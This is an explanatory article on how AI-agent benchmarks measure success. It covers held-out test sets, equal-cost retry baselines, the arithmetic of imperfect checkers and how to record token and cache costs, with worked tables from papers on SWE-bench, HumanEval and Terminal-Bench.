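# Held-out tests and cost accounting in benchmarks for AI agents

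## What an agent benchmark measures and who uses the score

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks and a program that grades the results. In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps to complete a task. It might search a codebase, run a command or change a customer's booking. The score is usually the share of tasks the agent completes. Researchers cite scores as evidence for new methods, companies use them to choose products, and people who study severe risks from AI use them to judge how close AI systems are to having a harmful ability.

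An agent's benchmark score can rise without the agent getting better at the work people want from it. The agent may have cost more to run, for instance because it tried each task several times, and cost accounting is meant to expose this. Its developers may also have fitted it to the tasks in the test. Held-out tests are meant to detect this by using tasks the developers have not seen.

### One task, from instructions to leaderboard

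SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The instructions for each task are the text of an issue posted on GitHub, the site where these projects keep their code. The issue text averages 195 words, and the codebase averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, *SWE-bench*, 2023). The agent has to change the code to resolve the issue, and it does not receive the tests that will grade the change.

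A language model only reads and writes text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The prompts, tools and control code that make it an agent are called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, and the model writes back a request, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model marks the task complete or the agent reaches its limit on tokens, money or time for the task. (Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, often words or parts of words, and companies charge for the use of their models by the token.) Some scaffolds offer separate tools for searching and editing. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminus 2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal window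 for the model to type into.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces one run, meaning a single attempt at a task from start to grading. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold, had to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It planned in round 1, read one of the project's test files and wrote a script to reproduce the bug in round 10, and wrote a debugging script in round 17. It ran tests in round 23, ran them again and cleaned up its files in round 28, and summarised the fix and stopped in round 31. Across all 500 tasks it was given, the model spent about a third of its rounds editing code and nearly as many searching and reading it.

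The grader then applies the agent's changes to the codebase and runs the project's tests. At least one of those tests failed before the human developers' own fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that nothing else has broken. The task counts as resolved if every test passes and as a failure otherwise, however close the agent came. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, find that most agent benchmarks reduce a run to a single pass or fail in this way. In one of their examples, the agent has to speed up a slow database query, and the test measures the new running time but keeps only whether it met a threshold.

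Another program, the harness, starts the runs, keeps the logs and adds up the results. The leaderboard shows only a name and a percentage. The percentage measures a model and a scaffold together, under a particular spending limit, but it is easy to misread as a measure of the model alone. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a common harness for nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They found only two on which anyone had tried the same scaffold with four or more of the models they were comparing.

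### The benchmarks that recur

A handful of benchmarks come up again and again in arguments about cost and held-out tasks.

- HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote by hand to test plain language models, and that developers later used for agents as well.
- SWE-bench has 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects.
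- SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made because, as *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains, some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or overly specific tests.
- WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, among them a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site.
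- TAU-bench, also written τ-bench, puts the agent in the place of a customer-service worker who must follow company policy while a second language model plays the customer; Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, began with a shop and an airline, and the benchmark now covers telecoms too.
- Terminal-Bench, in its version 2.0, has 89 hand-made tasks for an agent at a command line, from compiling code to training a model.

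### Why runs are long and benchmarks are short

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation with each one. Token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text in each, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that the instructions and tool descriptions take 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000 tokens of commands and output. After 30 rounds the transcript is 65,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,020,000 tokens in total: 5,000 on the first call, 7,000 on the second, and so on up to 63,000 on the thirtieth. In general, with *p* tokens at the start, *d* more per round and *n* calls, the model reads *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so 60 rounds would take 3,840,000 tokens, nearly four times as many as 30.

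Measured figures are about this large or larger. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, give the example of SWE-agent, a scaffold whose developers capped each run at $4, which at the time bought hundreds of thousands of tokens. Bai and colleagues found that a coding task for an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Newer benchmarks have longer tasks. On one with a three-hour limit, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, counted an average of 27.3 million tokens and about 260 model calls per task, at an estimated cost of $48. That estimate leaves out the discount many providers give for text the model has recently processed, which would lower the bill but not the token count.

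Expensive runs are one reason benchmarks stay small. With a $4 cap per task, a single pass through all of SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000, and Jimenez and colleagues had already released a 300-task "Lite" version partly because the full set was expensive to run. Li and colleagues put one pass through their 77 tasks at about $285 for the cheapest model they tried and about $30,600 for the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

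The tasks are also laborious to make. Each needs instructions, a working environment, a grader and usually a reference solution to show that the task can be solved. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept 2,294. For TAU-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for each simulated customer, then repeatedly ran an agent, read the transcript and reworded the instruction until they were sure that only one final state of the database could be correct. They ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for faults, and finished with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some TAU-bench tasks are still unsolvable after later revisions. Graders can take more work than the tasks themselves. Dong and colleagues cite OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, whose developers spent twice as much effort on each task's grader as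 on the task itself.

A benchmark this small is easy to overfit. A developer can read all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, and each is worth more than a percentage point of the score. Overfitting means fitting an agent to particular test tasks so that its score exceeds its performance on new ones. In the extreme case, as Kapoor and colleagues note, a lookup table of answers could get full marks on many agent benchmarks. A lookup table would soon be noticed, but a scaffold can contain subtler hints that its developer may not recognize as hints. Contamination is a separate problem, in which the model's training data contained the test tasks or their answers. The usual protection against overfitting is a held-out set, meaning tasks that the benchmark's makers keep from an agent's developers and use only to test it. If those tasks are also kept from the public, they are less likely to end up in training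 data.

### Three people reading the same score

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know what makes a system better, from "downstream" developers, who have to choose a system for a product. In safety work, a third group, forecasters, wants to know when a dangerous ability will arrive. All three groups may look at the same leaderboard, but each needs different facts that are missing from it.

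A researcher might find that an agent scores five points higher with a new way of checking its own code. If it also made three times as many model calls, the new method may have contributed nothing, because models answer somewhat at random and another attempt can succeed where the last one failed. The researcher therefore needs to know whether both agents had the same resources. Counting tokens or calls is often enough. Dollars are less suitable because prices fall, and a scientific comparison should still hold next year. The researcher also needs unseen tasks, and new ones of the same kind are enough to begin with, provided nobody used them for tuning. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), a paper on agents that do research, divides Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty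 in each. The agents may iterate only on the 36 development tasks.

A buyer needs to know the cost in dollars, at today's prices and for the buyer's own pattern of use. Dong and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench, yet among the four whose runs they could price, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The pattern of use can matter more than the price list. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives the model a book's text followed by all the questions about it. Readers would ask one question at a time, and a model that takes in the whole novel would have to process it again for each one. Kapoor and colleagues compared processing the whole novel with looking up only the relevant passages and found the two about equally accurate. Looking up passages cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth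 as much when the questions came one at a time.

A buyer will use an agent on future work, so they need evidence from tasks that resemble the intended job and differ from the development tasks in the ways that job is likely to change. A held-out set of Python bugs provides little evidence about how an agent will perform for a company that writes Java, and a web agent that does well on a frozen copy of a shop may fail when the real shop changes its layout.

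Forecasters of dangerous capabilities also use the score. They estimate when AI systems will be able to do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. A determined attacker may be willing to spend far more than a benchmark team, so it would be more useful for forecasters to know how the score rises with the spending limit, and whether it was still rising when the runs stopped, than to know the typical cost of a run. In the three-hour runs of Li and colleagues, 42% of the successes came after the first hour. A one-hour limit would have understated the ability of Tencent's model Hunyuan hy4, ranking it ninth instead of fourth.

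Unseen tasks are also the hardest part for the forecaster. Nobody can safely stage the dangerous event in full, so every test uses substitute tasks, and the forecaster has to know how well success on them carries over to the real event. The danger looks nearer than it is if the test tasks have leaked into training data, and further away if the spending limit is too low. The same score can contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. They also affect the time horizon, a common summary of agents' abilities. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes with a stated probability.

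### The complaints in *AI Agents That Matter*

Much of the recent argument about agent benchmarks goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, which five Princeton researchers released in July 2024 and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. They objected, among other things, that leaderboards ranked agents by accuracy and ignored cost. Since repeated calls to a model can raise accuracy, a developer could climb the ranking by spending more. On HumanEval, the researchers found that simple retrying did as well as elaborate agents. They asked for cost-controlled comparisons, which report or equalise what each agent cost to run. They also proposed plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents for which no other agent is both more accurate and cheaper.

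Kapoor and colleagues also complain that most of the 17 benchmarks they surveyed lacked a suitable held-out set. They hold benchmark developers responsible for this because it is much easier to design one test without shortcuts than to inspect every agent that takes it.

Leaderboards have since made some progress on reporting cost. The one that Kapoor and colleagues launched in 2025 plots accuracy against both dollars and tokens, and a few others now show a dollar figure beside each score. But cost reporting is still far from universal. Four of the ten leading Terminal-Bench agents that Dong and colleagues examined in 2026 had no token counts in their logs.

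## Checking whether a gain comes only from repeated attempts

Developers who add a planning or debugging step to an agent often also give it more attempts. Before crediting the new step with a gain, readers need to know how much of that gain the extra attempts alone would have produced.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose an agent gets up to *k* independent attempts at a task, solves it with probability *p* on each one, and is stopped by a perfect checker as soon as it has a right answer. The agent fails only if all *k* attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 0.3, the agent succeeds 30% of the time with one attempt and 83% of the time with up to five.

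Most real checkers make mistakes. Suppose this one accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong answer with probability *f*, and the agent hands in the first answer that passes. An attempt is right with probability *p*, and it is wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the agent tries again. Adding up the chances of a right answer on the first attempt, the second and so on gives a success rate of

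*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*) × (1 − [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]ᵏ).

The second factor approaches 1 as *k* grows, so accuracy cannot exceed *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), however many attempts are allowed. With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, accuracy is 73% after five attempts, and the ceiling is 81%. At that point, the checker has accepted a wrong answer on 17% of tasks and has accepted no answer on 10%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a version of this limit for checkers that also reject some right answers. If the checker accepts a right answer with probability *t*, the ceiling becomes *tp*/(*tp* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

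Both formulas assume that every task is equally hard. If the agent instead solves half the tasks 60% of the time and can never solve the other half, its average is still 30%, but repeated attempts with a perfect checker can never raise its score above 50%.

| Attempts allowed | Perfect checker | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Perfect checker, half the tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
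| 2 | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% | 50% |

Real benchmarks look more like the last column. In Iyengar's example, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves an average problem in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

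Repeated attempts also raise agents' scores by less than the simple formula predicts, since it assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed on every task. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The model DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five, compared with the 88% the formula predicts. Devstral-2, a stronger model in a minimal scaffold, went from 63.5% to 76.2%, compared with a predicted 99%.

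Measuring the effect of retrying is therefore better than calculating it from an average. If an agent has run *m* times on a task and succeeded *c* times, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task with two successes in ten runs, at least one of five attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Researchers call the average of this chance over all tasks pass@*k*.

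Records of repeated runs also show what each extra attempt costs. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) uses four runs per task, released by Bai and colleagues, of GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. It works out what would have happened if the agent had stopped at its first success.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Mean spending per task | Cost per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
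| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

Each additional solved task costs more because the easy tasks are solved first. Huang illustrates this with a benchmark where half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task solves half of the tasks on average. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt raises the total to only 59%. If every task had a 50% chance, the second attempt would raise it to 75%.

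### The HumanEval experiment

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether published coding agents did better than plain retrying on HumanEval's short Python problems. They chose three agents with public code and high reported scores. LDB runs the model's program step by step to debug it, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down why an attempt failed before it tries again.

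HumanEval problems come with a few example tests in the description, and a separate set of tests decides the score. The example tests can therefore serve as an imperfect checker. Kapoor and colleagues used a version of the benchmark with example tests for all 164 problems (the original has them for 161) and built three simple baselines that stop as soon as a program passes them:

- **Retry** calls GPT-4 up to five times with the same settings. The temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, stays at zero, but the answers still vary a little.
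- **Warming** also allows five attempts with GPT-4 but raises the temperature, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves on to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 if the tests keep failing.

The table gives each agent's mean accuracy over five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets, and the mean cost of one pass through all the problems. Where LDB has two model names in brackets, the first model wrote the code and the second debugged it. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment with older versions of the OpenAI models.

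| Agent | Accuracy | Cost | Accuracy, June 2023 models | Cost, June 2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 | 75.2% | $0.04 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 | 87.6% | $0.42 |
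| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 | 82.1% | $0.68 |
| LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 | 88.7% | $3.20 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 | 91.2% | $9.31 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-3.5) | 88.9% (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 | 86.7% | $8.71 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-4) | 92.9% (91.5–95.1) | $7.26 | 90.5% | $18.01 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
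| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 80.4% (78.7–83.5) | $9.49 | 77.4% | $8.97 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 | 83.5% | $360.02 |

Warming had a mean accuracy of 93.2% and cost $2.45. Only LDB with GPT-4 had a higher mean, by a tenth of a point, and it cost more than twice as much. Another version of LDB cost slightly less than warming, at $2.19, but was about two points less accurate. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming, and its best run scored lower than warming's worst. That agent and Reflexion both had lower means than a single call to GPT-4, though the ranges overlap.

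Escalation scored 4.6 points below a single call to GPT-4 because the example tests were an imperfect checker. The cheaper models sometimes wrote programs that passed these tests but failed the real ones, and once a wrong program had passed, GPT-4 was not called on that problem. But escalation was also very cheap, and it beat LDB with GPT-3.5 by nearly five points at less than half the cost.

Kapoor and colleagues ran the second experiment with the June 2023 models because newer models were more likely to have been trained on HumanEval, and memorized answers would inflate the scores of plain calls. The pattern was much the same, and warming came within a point of the best agent for about 40% of the price. This check is limited because HumanEval had been public since 2021, so the older models could have been trained on it too. LATS with GPT-3.5 was still running on one problem after five hours,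 so the researchers marked that problem wrong and left out its cost.

### What later work found on harder tasks

A single call to GPT-4 already solved about nine in ten HumanEval problems, which left little room for a scaffold to help. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and debugging might be useful on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

Some of the best later evidence comes from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which compares code-evolution systems with two baselines. Code-evolution systems prompt a model to improve and recombine earlier programs over many rounds, and they can contain thousands of lines of code. The first baseline samples many programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran without errors.

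On nine open-ended maths problems, with the same prompts and $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat a system called ShinkaEvolve on four. Sampling in rounds, where the model can see its earlier attempts, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because the runs were expensive, so a win on a single problem does not mean much. On ten hard optimisation tasks, where every method could write 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sampling in rounds beat a specialised agent, AIDE, in six, while independent sampling beat it in only two. Seeing earlier attempts therefore seems to matter for that kind of work. Gideoni and colleagues also point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on formal proofs and again found a very simple pipeline competitive.

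*EvoMAS* (2026) describes a method that designs teams of agents automatically, and reports a gain that repeated attempts did not match. On SWE-bench Verified, its teams solved 42.7% of tasks with 29 million tokens. The paper makes the right sort of comparison, with ten independent runs of SWE-agent from which a language model chose the best. These solved 37.8% with 40 million tokens. A second baseline is harder to interpret. Calling SWE-agent repeatedly until it had used 29 million tokens solved 33.6% of tasks, the same as a single run. Those calls may not have produced independent attempts, since *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that six separate runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 17.9% to 32.7%.

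*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares seven single-agent and multi-agent set-ups on ten benchmarks in a shared environment and finds gains on some tasks and losses on others. Elaborate designs can evidently beat retrying on hard tasks, but not consistently enough to assume they will without running the baselines.

### Which baselines to run, and at what spending

A fair test of a new design could go as follows.

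1. Give every agent the same model, tools and information. Hints in a prompt can matter more than the design. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a circle-packing problem with its usual expert hints, and it found the best known bound each time. Without the hints it found the bound once in three runs.
2. Run the new design and record its mean spending per task. Include failed runs and any calls to a model that checks or ranks answers.
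3. Run the plain agent once per task, then let it retry until its mean spending matches that of the new design. Reset the task between attempts, and use only a checker that the new design also has. If the attempts come out nearly identical, raise the temperature as in warming.
4. If cheaper models are available, try escalation at the same spending.
5. If there is no checker, replace retrying with a majority vote for tasks with short answers. For longer work, make several attempts and let the same judge choose that the new design uses.
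6. If the new design learns from its failures, add a baseline that simply shows the model its earlier attempts.
7. Repeat everything several times. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a lead of two or three points from one run could easily be luck.

The gain can be credited to the design if its accuracy exceeds that of the best of these baselines by more than the variation between runs. Matching their accuracy at a lower cost is also an improvement, and a plot of accuracy against cost would show it.

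Huang's figures for GPT-5 show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose adding a reviewing step to that agent lets it solve 67% of tasks at $0.77 each. That is about seven points better than a single attempt (59.7%), but worse than the plain agent with three attempts, which solves 68.5% for the same cost. The money would have been better spent on retries. Huang's retries stopped when the benchmark's own tests passed, so this comparison is fair only if the reviewing step could also see those test results. Dividing the reviewed agent's cost by the cost of a single attempt would not give the right number of attempts for matching spending. Four allowed attempts cost only 2.2 times as much as one, because the agent stops early on most tasks.

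If a developer tried many designs and kept the best, the winner needs a fresh test. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that search for scaffolds for competition maths questions. The scaffolds these systems picked scored more than ten points lower on new questions than on those used for the search, and all of them did worse than a plain majority vote. The systems were choosing from about 50 noisy scores, so they mostly picked scaffolds that had scored well by luck. Retesting the most promising fifth of the candidates with more repetitions led to a better choice, which did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

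### When retrying is a real ability

Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy. One objection is that users care about getting the task done, so if a program can check whether an answer is right, an agent that gets it right on the fifth attempt has still done the task.

The strongest evidence that repeated attempts alone can raise a score comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite. The share it solved rose from 15.9% to 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Retrying could also save money, since five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

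However, Brown and colleagues counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A programmer with a new bug usually has no ready-made tests for the fix. The 56% measures how often at least one attempt was right, and a user would still have to identify which one. On MATH, where the researchers had no automatic checker, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried picking an answer by vote or with a model trained to score answers, but the best of these methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

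The objection therefore holds to the extent that the checker is good and the user has access to it. Formal mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof checker such as Lean does not accept wrong proofs, so every gain from retrying there is real.

Tests for ordinary software are less reliable. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. When they ran the projects' full test suites, 7.8% of the fixes failed. They also checked a sample of suspicious fixes by hand and estimated that about 11% of all the fixes were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

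Agents that write their own tests can also miss faults in their work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 runs in which agents submitted faulty engineering simulations. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program passed those tests but failed on a distorted shape. Checkers can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports that about a third of a batch of 222 checkers written by a language model rejected every answer to their task, right or wrong. An agent relying on such a checker could retry forever.

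The share of accepted answers that are wrong also rises with the number of attempts. In the example where half the tasks are impossible, suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers. After one attempt, 19% of the accepted answers are wrong. After five, 34% are wrong, because by then most of the attempts are going to tasks the agent cannot solve. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in maths answers that human experts marked again. Accepted answers were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts.

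In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined whether a weak model can match a stronger one by retrying until a checker accepts its answer. They used HumanEval's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to judge whether the accepted answers were correct. If the weak model's accepted answers are correct less often than the strong model's single attempts, no number of retries will let it catch up. This was true of several models they compared with GPT-4o. They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good. The best number was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even if attempts cost nothing.

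A checker can accept a larger share of wrong answers from a better model. Iyengar found that HumanEval's standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models' accepted answers are wrong more often, because GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to catch. Evaluators therefore have to measure a checker's error rate separately for each model.

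Retrying also makes sense only if a failed attempt does no harm. A programming agent can throw away a bad fix, but a customer-service agent that has refunded the wrong order cannot start again. For work like that, the useful figure is the share of tasks the agent completes on every attempt. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of its tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

By contrast, someone trying to break into a computer can often fail many times with little consequence, and knows an attempt has worked when they get in. Success after many attempts therefore counts in a forecast of dangerous capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested agents with larger token budgets. But this doesn't justify crediting a new scaffold with a gain from repeated attempts, because the old scaffold could have been given just as many.

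## Recording what an agent run costs

To compare two agents at equal spending, evaluators need to know how much each one cost to run. This is hard to record because model providers charge several prices for the tokens in a single run, and some costs never appear on the provider's bill.

### What goes into the bill

Model providers charge for the tokens a model writes (output) and the tokens it reads (input). Most of an agent's input is text the model has already read, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call. Providers can keep their processing of that text in a cache, and they charge less when the next call begins with the same text. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore calculates the cost of a call as

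*C* = *uU* + *wW* + *rR* + *oO*,

where the capital letters are numbers of tokens and the small letters are their prices. *U* is ordinary input, *W* is new input that the provider also writes to the cache (often at a higher price), *R* is input read from the cache and *O* is output.

Cache reads can make up nearly all of an agent's input. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examines a company's use of Claude Opus for programming. The model read 15.31 billion tokens, 99.3% of them from the cache, and caching cut the bill by 88.6%. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost at every stage of a task, even at the discounted price. Evaluators cannot apply a standard discount, because savings vary by model. In the tests for *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), the best caching method saved 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% with GPT-5.2.

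Other pricing rules are easy to miss:

- Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some providers include these tokens in the output count and others bill them separately, so an evaluator can leave them out or count them twice. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) adds them only where the provider's output count omits them.
- Some providers charge more at busy times. The same benchmark always uses the peak rate.
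- Long prompts can cost more per token. For GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), a call with more than 272,000 input tokens doubles the input prices and raises the output price by half.
- The same model can cost more from another seller. The researchers behind *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* paid a 10% surcharge to use Claude and GPT models through Amazon's cloud.

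Besides tokens, agents may also pay for web searches, processors to train a model, or laboratory experiments. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) points out that conventional numerical search uses no language-model tokens but still needs computing time. A comparison in tokens alone would make it look free. The test itself also adds costs, such as running the second model that plays the customer in TAU-bench. Evaluators should list these costs separately, since a buyer with real customers will not pay them.

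Failed runs belong in the record because the user pays for them too. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens per task. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) divides the total bill for all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. If 60 successful runs cost $1 each and 40 failed runs cost $2 each, the cost per success is $140/60, or about $2.33. Averaging only the successful runs would give $1.

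### Why the record needs both tokens and dollars

Buyers need a figure in dollars, but prices can change quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering went from costing 83 times as much as other models to about half as much within two quarters. If the record also includes token counts, readers can recalculate the cost of an old run at today's prices. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues recommended including token counts and built a web page where readers could enter their own prices.

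A single token total is not enough to do this. In the invented run of 30 rounds, the model read 1,020,000 tokens. Suppose it also wrote 500 tokens in each round. If caching works perfectly, 957,000 of the tokens it read came from the cache. The table shows what this run would cost at the rates in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), with no extra charge for writing to the cache, and after two possible price cuts.

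| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Cost if the ordinary input price halves | Cost if the cached price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 63,000 | $0.20 | 1.26¢ | 0.63¢ | 1.26¢ |
| Cached input | 957,000 | $0.05 | 4.79¢ | 4.79¢ | 2.39¢ |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.50 | 0.75¢ | 0.75¢ | 0.75¢ |
| Total | 1,035,000 | | 6.80¢ | 6.17¢ | 4.40¢ |

Halving the ordinary input price, which most price lists put first, lowers the bill by only 9%, while halving the cached price lowers it by 35%. If the log had included only total input and output, the original cost could have been anywhere from 5.9¢ (all the input cached) to 21.2¢ (none of it). *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* reports a range in such cases rather than assuming there was no caching. When output counts are incomplete, *NatureBench* (2026) estimates them from the length of the agent's text, at about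 four characters per token, and marks the resulting figures with an asterisk.

Token totals can also mislead about which agent is cheaper. In the Bayesian optimization study, an agent called HERA used the most tokens of the four language-model methods. But it did not necessarily cost the most, because 94.0% of its input came from the cache, compared with 16.4% for one of the others.

Which agent costs less sometimes depends on the provider's prices. *Think or Remember* (2026) compares agents that keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation with agents that drop it. In calculations based on the same runs, dropping the reasoning cost more when the provider could reuse its processing of text the model had written, and less when the provider reused nothing.

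A leaderboard can keep agents' costs comparable by calculating them all from one dated price list. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) do this in *AstaBench*, a set of scientific research tasks for agents. They use a frozen copy of a public price list, include cache discounts, and recalculate every agent's cost if they update the list.

### Fixed and variable cost

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish fixed costs, which developers pay once to tune an agent before its first real task, from variable costs, which they pay each time it runs. If tuning costs *F* and each task costs *v*, the total cost for *n* tasks is *F* + *vn*.

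Kapoor and colleagues tested the trade-off on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. DSPy, a program for tuning prompts, normally adds up to eight worked examples to each prompt, which raises the cost of every call. They changed the tuning to look for shorter prompts that were just as accurate. With GPT-3.5, this raised the tuning cost from about $0.03 to $2.71 but lowered the cost of 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17. The agent found the right articles at least as often with the new prompts.

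The extra tuning pays for itself after about 1,280 questions. On the 200 questions in the test, the shorter prompts would cost $3.06 with tuning included, compared with $0.80 for the standard ones. Over 100,000 questions, they would cost about $177 instead of $384. A buyer therefore needs the fixed and variable costs separately and an estimate of how many tasks the agent will do, not just a total for the test or a cost per task.

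These fixed costs cover only payments for model use, and engineers' time can cost far more. Bragg and colleagues note that their best agent, which scored 53.0% on AstaBench, took much more engineering work to build than a simple general-purpose agent that scored nine points lower.

### Why parameter counts and price lists mislead buyers

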